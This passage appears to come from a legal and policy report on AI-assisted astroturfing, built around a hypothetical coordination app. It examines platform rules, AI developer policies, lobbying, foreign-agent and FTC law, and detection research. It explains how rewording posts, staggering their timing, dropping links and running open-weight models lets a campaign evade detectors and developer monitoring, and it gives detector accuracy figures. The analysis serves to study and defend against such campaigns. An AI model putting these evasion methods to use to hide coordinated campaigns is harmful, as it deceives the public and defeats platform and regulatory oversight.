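The Bloomberg campaign said it had asked its organisers to identify themselves as working for Bloomberg and had not intended to mislead anyone. If organisers followed that instruction, readers knew whose message they were seeing, but the organisers could still lose their accounts for repeating it. An AI that reworded each message would have removed the repetition that exposed the coordination without making the campaign any more open. Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, argued in Slate later that year that coordination and authenticity are matters of degree, and that platforms had not explained where they set the threshold.

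A case in Arizona involved both real and invented people. In September 2020 The Washington Post reported that Turning Point Action, a conservative youth group, was paying teenagers around Phoenix, some of them minors, to post messages supporting Donald Trump. The teenagers copied lines from a shared document, and some posted from their own accounts. Twitter suspended at least 20 accounts for platform manipulation and spam. The group replied that this was activism by real people who believed what they posted.

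Facebook traced the campaign to Rally Forge, a marketing firm that worked for Turning Point. In October it banned the firm and removed 200 Facebook accounts, 55 pages and 76 Instagram accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. It relied on evidence of false identities, as some accounts used the names of invented people and others used slight variations on the names of the people running them. The removals therefore don't show that Facebook objected to genuine teenagers posting supplied text. Facebook did not ban Turning Point, so an organiser could apparently stay on the platform by hiring a contractor to take the risk of a ban.

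Facebook developed a separate policy for genuine accounts after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. An internal review, which BuzzFeed News published that April, found that the company had been slow to act against "Stop the Steal" partly because its rules focused on fake accounts and the movement consisted mostly of real people. In September 2021 Facebook announced that it would act against "coordinated social harm", meaning groups of mostly genuine users who organise to break its rules repeatedly and cause harm. Robertson, in *Facebook will treat coordinated rule breakers using real accounts like troll farms*, described the policy as extending Facebook's existing methods to campaigns that don't involve impersonation.

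The first target was Querdenken, a German movement that opposed Covid-19 restrictions. Ten days before a federal election, Facebook removed fewer than 150 accounts, pages and groups, citing health misinformation, hate speech and incitement to violence. It also blocked links to the movement's websites but did not ban all discussion of Querdenken. Facebook set no public threshold for how many violations make a movement a harmful network, so other protest groups could not judge whether they were at risk.

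Meta's policy on coordinated social harm would not help against most cyborg campaigns. It applies only when users break some other rule together, and a polite post supporting a candidate doesn't break any. Meta's current rule on inauthentic behaviour also doesn't mention coordinated social harm.

Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes a more recent case that comes closer to the problem of real people secretly directed by someone else. Freelance social media managers in several African countries, including Mali, Nigeria and South Africa, ran a pro-Russian campaign. Some had profiles on the freelance job site Upwork. Meta believed they were probably working for people in Russia and mostly didn't know it. They created pages that posed as local news outlets, and often ran the same or slightly altered advertisements within two days of each other, which suggested that someone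 was sending them instructions.

Meta removed 67 Facebook accounts, 70 pages and two groups. About 621,400 accounts had followed the pages, and the network had spent around $107,300 on advertisements. Meta relied particularly on the freelancers' attempts to evade checks on political advertisements and their use of fake accounts to return after earlier removals. It did not treat the hidden direction as a sufficient reason for removal. A poster in variant B, who does not hide their name or location and buys no advertisements, would neither evade these checks nor use fake accounts to return.

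Meta's rule applies equally to domestic campaigns, so a campaign that did use false identities would not be exempt because it lacked a foreign sponsor. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a domestic campaign that the company attributed to the Pakistani military's public relations wing. The campaign used invented journalists and activists, supposedly from Balochistan, to promote the central government to other Pakistanis.

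### Would the Victory App break the rules?

LogiVote has presented its use of real people as a way to avoid platforms' rules on bots. On Facebook and Instagram, that is largely correct. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a commercial network that used AI to write comments suited to the posts they appeared under, much as the Victory App does. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts from the network, including clusters of automated fakes that the operators used to boost their main accounts. If LogiVote's customers post similar comments themselves, the rule Meta applied to the network does not cover them.

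The app's rewards may count as payment even if the app avoids the rules on bots. Supporters earn coins for their comments, and Meta's spam policy prohibits exchanging content for "something of monetary value". Coins that supporters cannot spend probably have no such value, and a meeting with the candidate is hard to price. If supporters could exchange the coins for cash or gift cards, the app would clearly be buying posts, which the policy prohibits. The group in variant C would also break the policy unless each post carried the branded-content label. The label would tell readers about the payment, so the posts would no longer look spontaneous.

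On X, the Victory App's organiser could argue that the app helps supporters coordinate authentically. X's rule against paying people to inflate metrics is a greater risk, especially since X counts replies as a metric and the app mainly generates replies. But the organiser wants the replies to answer a hostile post, not to raise its reply count. If X applied the rule to every organised reply, it would prohibit most of the coordination that it expressly permits. The defence would be weaker if the app gave coins for likes or reposts, which serve mainly to raise a count.

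TikTok's 2023 text fits unpaid posters poorly because it covers deception about the account, and their accounts are what they appear to be. TikTok could argue that an account that posts mainly on the app's instructions misleads people about its purpose. That argument would be more convincing for a supporter who opened an account just to earn coins than for one who also posts holiday videos. The payments in variant C would break TikTok's separate ban on paid political promotion, even if the posters disclosed them.

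YouTube's rule covers "deceptive" comments that drive traffic or engagement, but its example is a user who posts the same invitation to their channel under hundreds of videos. A comment that defends a candidate and contains no link is very different. The ban on AI mass production also targets repetitive material, and would be more relevant to an organiser with many channels of its own than to 5,000 viewers who each post one comment.

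Supporters might still lose access to any of these platforms for posting too often. Meta may restrict accounts that post very frequently, and X prohibits high-volume unsolicited replies. An app could avoid this by limiting how many alerts it sends each person.

Variant D is no easier for the platforms to address. Most of their rules on payment and deception cover political issues as well as candidates, but the company does not pay its supporters. TikTok's restriction on creators' pay covers only supporting or opposing a candidate for office. An organiser running an issue campaign there could therefore more easily argue that the platform's rules allowed its payments, although TikTok could invoke its broader ban on paid political promotion.

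### Why platforms may act when governments could not

The First Amendment restricts governments, so a private platform can remove political speech that a legislature could not prohibit. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered whether a state may limit that power. Florida and Texas had passed laws against what they regarded as unfair removals by large platforms. The Texas law prohibited removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint.

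The Court returned both cases to the lower courts because those courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that choosing and arranging posts in a feed such as Facebook's is expressive under the First Amendment, much as a newspaper's choice of articles is. A state may not interfere with those choices "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". By that reasoning, Texas could not force Facebook to show the 5,000 posts in its main feed.

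Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, agreed with returning the cases to the lower courts but considered the majority's discussion of feeds non-binding. The majority left open how the First Amendment applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and doesn't apply the platform's own standards. The Court also did not separately analyse comments under other people's posts, where the Victory App's comments would appear. But federal law also shields platforms from lawsuits over most good-faith removals.

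A platform with the right to remove posts may prefer not to. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and concentrate on serious violations. By its own later figures, more than 90 percent of its removals on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct, so about one in ten was a mistake. Mistakes would be especially awkward with AI-written posts, because a person who posts one may sincerely agree with it, and someone who wrote a similar post without help could lose an account for resembling a campaign.

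The December 2025 rewrite is consistent with this caution. Meta now says that when an operation takes over or targets a genuine page or community, the company may remove the people responsible and leave uninvolved users in place. In a cyborg campaign this could protect sincere posters, but it might leave Meta with little to remove, because the organiser may have no account and sends its instructions through an app outside the platform.

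Platforms also have political reasons to limit enforcement. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into what it called censorship by technology platforms. A company that closed the accounts of thousands of one candidate's genuine supporters would be an obvious target for such an inquiry. When Facebook still had the broader rule, Gleicher (2020) acknowledged a related difficulty in *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, writing of "gray areas" between acceptable and deceptive behaviour. Gleicher also said that Facebook acted against some deception that fell short of the coordinated offence.

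Platforms still enforce rules against covert campaigns. Meta's August 2026 report covers networks from Russia, Iran, Israel and elsewhere. But the enforcement that remains mostly depends on proving a false identity, so LogiVote's method is relatively safe from it.

### Can AI developers stop the drafts?

The company that supplies the language model could stop a campaign earlier. If an app depends on one model, the supplier can close the app vendor's account and cut off drafts for all 5,000 posters at once, without judging any individual post.

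OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit using its services for political campaigning or lobbying. Read literally, that would cover all four variants, including the candidate's own committee in variant A. Anthropic's policy is narrower. In September 2025 the company dropped a broad ban on campaign content but continued to prohibit deceptive political uses and the targeting of voters. Its policy also prohibits creating artificial political movements that misrepresent their source or scale. This prohibition fits a concealed coordination app better than any of the social media rules do, because it does not depend on fake accounts. A campaign that used the same company's model to draft a candidate's speech would not breach this prohibition.

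Developers have enforced such rules unevenly. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended the company behind Dean.Bot, an AI imitation of the presidential candidate Dean Phillips that a super PAC had commissioned to talk to voters. In June 2025 it reported banning accounts that it linked to a marketing firm in the Philippines. The accounts had used ChatGPT to write large numbers of short comments about politics there, many favourable to President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. But in August 2023 The Washington Post found that ChatGPT would write campaign messages for particular groups of voters, even though OpenAI's rules already prohibited this.

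The Washington Post reported in September 2026 that 39 congressional candidates had paid for OpenAI subscriptions. The payments do not prove violations, because a campaign could use ChatGPT for permitted office work, such as organising a calendar or checking a spreadsheet. But this makes a total ban on campaigning hard to police. OpenAI would have to distinguish campaigning from office work in a campaign's account, and it may not be able to tell which is which from a request to rewrite one paragraph.

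A coordination app makes this somewhat easier, because a vendor that requests 5,000 versions of the same endorsement leaves a recognisable pattern in the developer's records. The vendor could avoid that scrutiny by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The model's licence might still prohibit deceptive campaigns, but the developer would not see the requests and would have no account to close.

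## Which other US laws look for a hidden director behind a speaker?

The company in variant D faces little risk under election law, antitrust law or most platform rules. US laws on lobbyists, agents of foreign interests and people with a reason to recommend a product could still matter, because they depend on who pays for or directs a message and require no proof of coordination with a candidate. Some state lobbying laws would require the company to identify itself. The foreign-agent and product-recommendation laws would do so only if the facts changed.

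### Lobbying through other people's letters

Congress passed a law in 1946 that required lobbyists to register and report their finances. The committee reports on the bill listed three kinds of lobbyist, the first of which never visited the Capitol but stirred up letters and telegrams from all over the country. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the case that tested the law, prosecutors alleged that a Texas farm organisation and several individuals had tried to influence laws on farm prices without registering or reporting as required. Part of the campaign's money had gone on persuading other people to write to Congress.

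The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the main registration and reporting rules, after narrowing them to "direct communication" with members of Congress. Letters from third parties could still be covered, because the Court counted an "artificially stimulated letter campaign" as a form of direct pressure. Chief Justice Earl Warren reasoned that legislators cannot look into every pressure on them, and that special interests may drown out the public while "masquerading as proponents of the public weal". Congress still allowed such pressure and only wanted to know who was paying whom, and how much. This reasoning did not depend on whether the letter writers meant what they wrote.

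The current federal law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, is narrower because the duty to register depends on a lobbyist's own contacts with officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Grassroots Lobbying* explains that a firm need not register if it only runs grassroots campaigns, which urge members of the public to contact officials, however much its clients pay. In 2007 the Senate considered requiring disclosure from firms that earned more than a set amount from such campaigns, but it removed the provision by 55 votes to 43. Congress chose to leave this gap, since *Harriss* would have allowed it to require more.

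If the company also employs lobbyists who meet members of Congress, it may already file federal reports. Companies that choose to report under the tax code's definition of lobbying must include grassroots spending in their totals, according to *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots, Grasstops, and Public Affairs Campaigns* (2025), advice to clients from the law firm Wiley. But no one could tell from the total that the company had paid for an app.

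Many states require more. The law firm King & Spalding counts as many as 36 where grassroots activity could trigger registration or reporting. Wiley puts the threshold at $5,000 in New York and California, and in California even a group that employs no lobbyist must report certain spending above that amount. Alabama, Oklahoma and Utah require nothing from people who do only grassroots work, according to the LobbyComply Blog.

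Courts have mostly upheld the state laws. In 1974 Washington's supreme court said that striking down the law there would leave a loophole for indirect lobbying, but the court refused to let the state demand an organisation's membership list. In 1985 a federal appeals court upheld Minnesota's law against the National Rifle Association, which had urged about 54,000 of its members in the state to contact their legislators. The judges thought the state had the same interest in an organised letter campaign whether or not the writers belonged to the group behind it.

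Another appeals court upheld Florida's law in 1996. It suggested that disclosure may be more valuable when pressure is indirect, because officials then find it harder to tell where the pressure comes from. That argument is stronger for AI-written messages, which don't even share a template. Montana's supreme court had ruled the other way in 1981, on disclosure requirements that voters had adopted. The courts that upheld these laws applied First Amendment tests, but considered a duty to report spending much less burdensome than a limit on speech.

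So the company in variant D would probably have to file a report if it spent more than $5,000 running its campaign against a state bill in New York or California. In some other states, the result might depend on where the supporters post. The Minnesota law that the court upheld covered people who urged others to communicate with public officials. It would cover an app that had supporters reply to legislators' posts, but less clearly one that had them post to their friends. Washington's broader definition included any programme addressed to the public and designed mainly to influence legislation.

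A report to a state office doesn't reach the people who read the posts unless a journalist finds it. Pennsylvania also requires grassroots publications to carry a notice naming whoever made or financed the spending on the communication. Here the state would have to decide whether the communication is the directive or each post. If it is the directive, 5,000 supporters would learn who the organiser is, but their readers would not. If it is each post, because the company paid for the software that wrote it, every supporter would have to publish the company's name with the message. The second reading would deal with the deception, but it would also label what the supporters regard as their own speech.

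### Comments in other people's names

Campaigns against government decisions often email officials as well as post in public. In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality in and around Los Angeles, was considering fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. It usually received a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 opposing the fees. The board rejected the plan seven to five.

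Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the comments to CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had taken credit for the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive told a trade publication that the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region.

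It is unclear how many of the named people had agreed to send a comment. The agency wrote to a small sample of them and only five answered. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. These replies are good reason to suspect that some comments were unauthorised, but five are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 were, and the agency said it could not draw a definitive conclusion. It is also unclear what the AI did. CiviClick sells software that helps to write individual letters, but it did not respond to reporters who asked about the campaign.

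The comments may not have decided the vote either, although insiders thought they influenced it. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about the cost.

Klink did not tell the Los Angeles Times who had paid for the campaign, and state lobbying law may not have required anyone to report it. California's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) advises that the law does not regulate lobbying of local government agencies. In a letter held by the FPPC (1978), the oil company Atlantic Richfield wrote that the commission's staff did not consider the same air district a "state agency" for lobbying reports. That advice is nearly fifty years old, and the commission might decide differently today.

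A similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area left more financial records. The Bay Area Council, a business group, paid a software company that uses AI, and the company sent the local air district at least 85 letters about the district's rules on gas water heaters. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that lobbying disclosures showed Chevron had given the council about $150,000 in the quarter when the council ran the campaign. The council did not answer questions about what the money was for. Lobbying disclosures can therefore reveal a payment without showing whether it paid for any messages.

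Here, too, some people had not agreed to take part, and the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 emails were sent in their names, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club supported the Southern California rules and is not a neutral source, but the newspaper made the finding.

A much larger case shows what investigators can prove when they can demand records. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A broadband industry group had spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. Its contractors were supposed to recruit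 real supporters, with offers such as gift cards and sweepstakes entries, but nearly all of the contractors used real people's names and addresses and fabricated their consent. A college student who opposed repeal used software to submit 7.7 million comments under invented names.

Three of the contractors agreed to pay more than $4.4 million in penalties. The attorney general did not find that the broadband companies had broken the law, because the contractors had hidden the fraud from them. The case against the contractors was about impersonation, so it did not matter whether the comments were coordinated. A woman who finds her name on a comment she never saw can give powerful evidence by saying so. In variant D every supporter chose to post, so nobody could give such evidence.

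Environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the CiviClick campaign, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). State lawmakers later made a similar request to the attorney general. Neither office appears to have announced an investigation, but the legislature responded with a new law. It passed its final votes by 74 to 0 and 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026.

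The law prohibits knowingly using AI to "falsely represent that a natural person" submitted information to a government agency or otherwise engaged with one. It also bars AI systems from counting as members of the public under several state laws on records, meetings and rulemaking. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the full text. The bill's sponsor cited the CiviClick comments as a reason for it. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected that officials would have to question people about their comments to find out whether AI had written them.

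Legislators then narrowed the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), the amendments were meant to separate fraud from helpful uses of AI, such as assistance for people with disabilities. Californians may still use AI for their own dealings with an agency if they do so about as often as a person ordinarily would. Five thousand supporters who each approve one AI-written email would therefore comply, and so would the company that organised them.

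A harder case would be an app that asked supporters for permission once and then sent emails in their names for months. A supporter might never have seen a particular email, so a court would have to decide whether the app had falsely represented that the supporter submitted it. Even if the court found a violation, the law would not require the organiser's name to appear anywhere.

### Foreign agents, including those who don't know it

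The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 requires people who engage in political activities in the United States for a foreign principal to name that principal, which can be a government, party, company or individual abroad. They must register with the Justice Department, report their activities and finances, and label the material they distribute. The statute applies to anyone who acts "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of the principal, or of an intermediary whom the principal directs or largely finances.

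"Request" is the weakest of those words, and potentially the broadest. The leading decision is *Attorney General v. Irish Northern Aid Committee* (1982), about a New York group that raised money for Northern Ireland. The group had already registered, but the government wanted it to name the Provisional Irish Republican Army as a principal. The federal appeals court in New York agreed, holding that a foreign principal need not control an agent as an employer controls an employee. It placed a request "somewhere between a command and a plea".

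The court worried that a literal reading would cover anyone who responded to an appeal from abroad. It therefore looked at the circumstances, including whether the principal had approached particular people or a limited group, and how specific the requested action was. A general plea for political support is less likely to count than an instruction to take a specific action.

A coordination app's directives would be unusually specific, since each one goes to a named person and supplies the words to publish. But 5,000 volunteers are hardly a limited group. If the company in variant D were secretly financed by a foreign government and ran the campaign at that government's request, it would have to register. The statute also covers requests made through an intermediary, so a very literal reading could require every supporter to register too. A court seems unlikely to go that far with people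 who each copied one message, since the company's registration would give the public the same information.

In September 2024, federal prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with conspiring to violate FARA and to launder money. According to the indictment, RT channelled nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company, which reporters identified as Tenet Media. The company paid well-known right-wing American commentators to make videos. Prosecutors said that its founders knew the money came from Russia, but that two of the commentators were told it came from a wealthy European investor who did not exist.

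The commentators mostly chose their own subjects, and many of their views suited Russia without any prompting, but RT's employees sometimes asked for particular coverage. After gunmen attacked a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024, an RT employee using a false name allegedly asked for coverage blaming Ukraine and the United States. A founder replied that one commentator was willing to do it. Prosecutors did not charge the commentators, several of whom said they were victims of the scheme.

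FARA's criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations, so a speaker who does not know that a foreign principal exists is unlikely to face them. Requiring such a speaker to disclose the principal would also be pointless, since they would repeat whatever false story they had been told. The same is true of supporters who use a coordination app run by a group with a bland name. A duty to identify the organiser can work only if it falls on someone who knows who the organiser is, usually the organiser or the app's vendor.

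FARA requires nothing of an ordinary American company opposing a bill on its own behalf, and exemptions cover much of the lobbying by private foreign businesses. Enforcement has also become less likely since Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors in February 2025 to reserve criminal FARA charges for conduct resembling traditional espionage.

Some states have moved in the opposite direction, as Venable's *“Baby FARA” Laws Are Growing Up* (2025) describes. Arkansas, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and Texas adopted laws in 2025 that require disclosure of lobbying and other advocacy for certain foreign principals. *Five States Enact ‘FARA-Lite’ Laws, With Implementation Underway* (Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues, 2025) warns that these laws may apply to American subsidiaries of foreign companies and other American companies with foreign owners. If the company in variant D had a foreign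 owner, it might have to register in one of those states even though no foreign government was involved.

### Endorsements and AI-written reviews

The Federal Trade Commission's rules on endorsements could apply if the 5,000 supporters were recommending a brand of water heater. The FTC's Endorsement Guides require endorsers to clearly disclose a "material connection" to the seller if people would not expect it and it could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. Payment can count as a material connection, and so can the chance of winning a prize. The Victory App's users do not have to disclose that they are competing to meet a candidate, but they would probably have to disclose a similar arrangement if they earned coins for praising a water heater in the hope of meeting the manufacturer's chief executive.

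The difference comes from the FTC's authority. The Guides explain how the agency applies a statute against deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce", and they define an endorsement as an advertising or promotional message for a product. Candidates and bills are not products, so even the paid posts in variant C fall outside the Guides and are left to the election rules. Political speech also has stronger constitutional protection than advertising, which would make the Guides harder to extend.

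Variant D involves a company, so the line between political speech and advertising is less clear. The Guides' definition of a product includes a brand, a company and an industry. A post that opposes a tax on gas heaters is political, but one that adds that this company's heater is cheap and safe to run starts to look like an advertisement. If the poster works for the company or receives a discount from it, the FTC could argue that the poster must disclose the connection. The company could avoid the issue by limiting the drafts to the bill.

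Even where the Guides apply, they would not always expose an organised campaign. They require disclosure of a connection that might affect the endorser's credibility, and an unpaid enthusiast who copies a company's text may have no such connection. The FTC could still act if the text described experiences the person never had.

In September 2024, the agency brought a case against Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing assistant. One of the tool's functions wrote reviews and testimonials. It could produce a detailed review from a few words of input, often with specific claims that the user had not supplied. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. The commissioners voted three to two to accuse Rytr of giving its users the means to deceive consumers. In December, they finalised a settlement that banned the company from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews.

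Andrew Ferguson, one of the two Republican commissioners who voted against the case, objected that the complaint did not identify any false review that anyone had posted. People might also use such a tool to draft an honest review. Ferguson later became chairman, and on 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside. It now said that the complaint had not met the legal requirements for a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration had told the agency to look for past orders of that kind.

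Ferguson had a point about the evidence, since an unpublished draft deceives nobody. But a coordination app such as the Victory App also checks that each text is online. A vendor that sold the same service to a manufacturer would have records showing which reviews its users had published. If those reviews described water heaters that the users had never owned, the FTC could bring a case with the evidence it lacked against Rytr.

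## How could coordination be proved when every post is worded differently?

A vendor's records could show who wrote a post and who asked for it, but investigators usually start with public posts, looking for similarities that chance and shared opinions would not explain. These similarities used to be fairly easy to find when the astroturfers were hired. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, a 2022 comparison of campaigns on several continents, attributes their repetitive behaviour to a lack of motivation, since people who don't care about a cause spend little time varying their posts. Language models can now vary the posts for them.

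### What researchers look for

Most detection methods build a network that connects two accounts if they do the same thing, such as sharing the same web address within a set time. *Setting the clock* (2026) explains that these networks can connect people who have never interacted. The methods therefore suit cases involving a coordination app, whose users may not know one another.

The number of matching posts means little until researchers adjust it for how much each account publishes. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) found that raw counts ranked large news channels highest because they all cover the same events, so it divided the number of matches by the square root of the product of the two channels' post counts. If two news channels publish 2,000 posts each and have 50 matches, their connection scores 0.025. If two campaign channels publish 100 posts each and have 10 matches,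 their connection scores 0.1, four times as much. A channel's suspicion score is the sum of its five highest connection scores.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis used this method to test five signals on Telegram, a messaging service with public broadcast channels. They took real posts from up to 195 channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, and added invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels, with all the campaign posts written by AI. Because they had added the campaigns themselves, they knew which channels a detector should find. The table gives the probability that a detector ranks a random campaign channel above a random ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

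| Signal | What counts as a match | Easy campaign | Careful campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated text | Same text within an hour | Perfect if channels copy | 0.36–0.53 if AI rewords each post |
| Shared links | Same web address within an hour | Perfect if posts carry the link | Uninformative without it |
| Close timing | Posts in the same two-minute periods more often than activity predicts | 0.95–0.97 if all post within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 if posts are spread over six hours |
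| Similar words | Heavy overlap in words and word pairs within six hours | 0.86–0.93 for reworded posts with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 for vague claims |
| Similar meaning | Closely related meaning within six hours | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 at one a day, with vague claims |

An organiser with a language model can reword posts, stagger them and leave out links with almost no effort, but similarity of meaning is harder to remove. To measure it, a model converts each post into a list of numbers, and posts with similar meanings get similar numbers even if one is in English and the other in Russian. Comparing posts this way detected every campaign in which each channel posted the message four times a day.

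It did much worse against quiet campaigns. With one campaign post a day and a vague message, its ranking scores still looked good, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found an average of one campaign channel in the easier version and usually none in the harder one. The rest were ordinary outlets that resembled each other even more than the campaign channels did.

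The 5,000 posters in the worked example could use the app even less often. A supporter might use it once a week and post about football the rest of the time, leaving very little to compare. Some methods would exclude this person at the start. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) excluded users with fewer than ten relevant reposts or replies, which removed some coordinated users.

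A longer time window catches staggered posts but also matches more people who had the same thought independently. Antonakaki and Ioannidis compared meanings within a six-hour window, while *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) compared texts over a year and connected two users if they had posted even one pair of similar texts.

### Looking for AI-written text

Another approach is to identify AI-written posts, then check whether they cluster. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, mixed GPT-written messages into real data and tested several detectors. The best was based on RoBERTa, an older language model that researchers often train to classify text. Grimme then grouped the suspected messages by user, time and topic, and recovered clear patterns from the artificial campaigns. The same method showed increasing AI-generated content and coordinated activity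 in real posts about the 2024 US presidential election.

The artificial campaigns are stronger evidence than the election result, because nobody has a complete list of the real campaigns in 2024 to check that result against. A cluster of AI-written posts can also be innocent, since many people ask a chatbot to tidy up their opinions and are likely to do so at the same time when a big story breaks.

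Detectors of AI text are also easier to evade than tests on standard models suggest. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), a detector correctly classified more than 99 percent of posts from OpenAI's standard GPT-4o, but its accuracy fell to between 72 and 80 percent on posts from versions trained further to write like social media users. An app that imitated each supporter's earlier posts, as Kunst and colleagues describe, might reduce accuracy in a similar way.

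### What tests on real accounts have found

Much earlier work looked for automated accounts, which is a different problem. Ng, Robertson and Carley (2024), in *Cyborgs for strategic communication on social media*, studied 3.1 million Twitter users who regularly discussed the coronavirus or the 2020 US election. A program scored each account daily on how much it resembled a bot. The researchers called an account a cyborg if it repeatedly switched between the bot and human labels within a month and its score changed substantially each time. About 16 percent of the regular users in the coronavirus data and 21 percent in the election data met this definition.

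The researchers labelled a sample of the accounts by hand and found that 36 percent were activists and 27 percent were politicians, celebrities or other well-known people. Twitter had suspended another quarter. Some accounts may not have been automated, since a social media manager who reposts many announcements can look like a bot. The method therefore picks out busy activists and would probably miss a supporter who pastes one AI-written comment by hand.

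More recent work also uses genuine accounts, but mainly as the innocent comparison group. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compares 1,140 coordinated bots with 1,140 human accounts. Both groups changed their patterns of activity by similar amounts over time, but the bots made larger changes to the kind of content they posted. No published test appears to cover real people who knowingly post text from an organiser's software, so nobody can say how often a detector would find them.

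### Why most of the people flagged could be innocent

Even an apparently accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 1,000,000 people post about a tax bill, and 5,000 of them are following an organiser's app. A detector that catches 90 percent of the 5,000 and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 4,500 people correctly and 9,950 wrongly.

The detector correctly flags 4,500 people, but it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 995,000, which is 9,950 people. Only about 31 percent of the 14,450 people it flags were following the app. An investigator who picked one of them at random would probably question someone who had nothing to do with the app.

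A laboratory test can hide this problem. If researchers tried the same detector on 5,000 app users and 5,000 other people, it would wrongly flag only 50 people, and 99 percent of its flags would be correct. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) describes a related problem in bot detection, where testing on random samples of ordinary users often inflates the results. It recommends testing detectors on innocent people who post as often as bots do.

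Error rates in the Telegram test varied widely between campaigns. For the quiet campaign that was hardest to detect, a threshold that caught 80 percent of the campaign channels also flagged 16.6 percent of the ordinary ones. Among the million people in the invented example, those rates would produce 4,000 correct flags and about 165,000 false ones. For the loud campaigns, at most 0.3 percent of ordinary channels were flagged, and at that rate more than half of the flags in the example would be correct. People are not Telegram channels, so neither rate can be used to predict the results of a real investigation.

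The total number of flags might still show that a campaign exists, even if it can't show who belongs to it. In the invented example, the detector should flag about 10,000 people if there is no campaign, so 14,450 would be a large excess. But that inference depends on knowing the false positive rate very precisely. If the tax bill were unusually big news and the rate rose from 1 percent to just under 1.45 percent, the detector would flag 14,450 people without any organiser.

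### Fans, activists and people who were persuaded

Some groups coordinate openly for harmless reasons. Fans of a pop group may agree to post a hashtag at a set hour to get a new album trending. A charity may give its members a paragraph to adapt and send before a vote. According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), detection relies on the assumption that legitimate users behave with some individuality, and these people have deliberately given up some of that. A detector that flags them correctly identifies coordination, but its score does not show whether anyone has hidden an organiser or broken a rule.

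People can look coordinated without having planned anything. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) distinguishes intentional coordination from collective behaviour that emerges by itself, such as when thousands of people react to the same speech.

A successful campaign makes its members harder to separate from the people it persuades. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a simulated Telegram, where AI agents played the ordinary channels. When some of those channels followed campaign channels, they began to repeat the campaign's claims in their own posts, and the detector then flagged many of them as campaign members. People who are persuaded by the 5,000 posts and repeat the argument may likewise resemble the original posters.

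In the simulation, one model wrote all the ordinary channels, which were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, and none of the detectors worked. Real platforms are far from that level of similarity, but detection could become harder as more people use AI to write their posts.

Detectors may also wrongly flag some political groups more often than others. In the hardest quiet campaign on real Telegram data, the meaning detector wrongly flagged 27 percent of channels aligned with Iran, 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. The word-overlap detector had a different bias, flagging 62.5 percent of Israeli channels during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The exact rates are unreliable because there were only eight Israeli channels, but a regulator that chose its targets by score could unintentionally investigate one side more than the other.

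### Does similar behaviour show an agreement?

Even if an investigator has correctly identified the group, its members' behaviour may not reveal whether they agreed on a plan, as a simulation from the University of Southern California suggests. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) put 50 AI agents on an imitation of X. Ten were operators instructed to promote a candidate and a hashtag, and forty played ordinary users.

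The researchers compared three conditions and ran each three times. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met regularly to review results and propose tactics, and a separate agent turned the proposals into a shared strategy.

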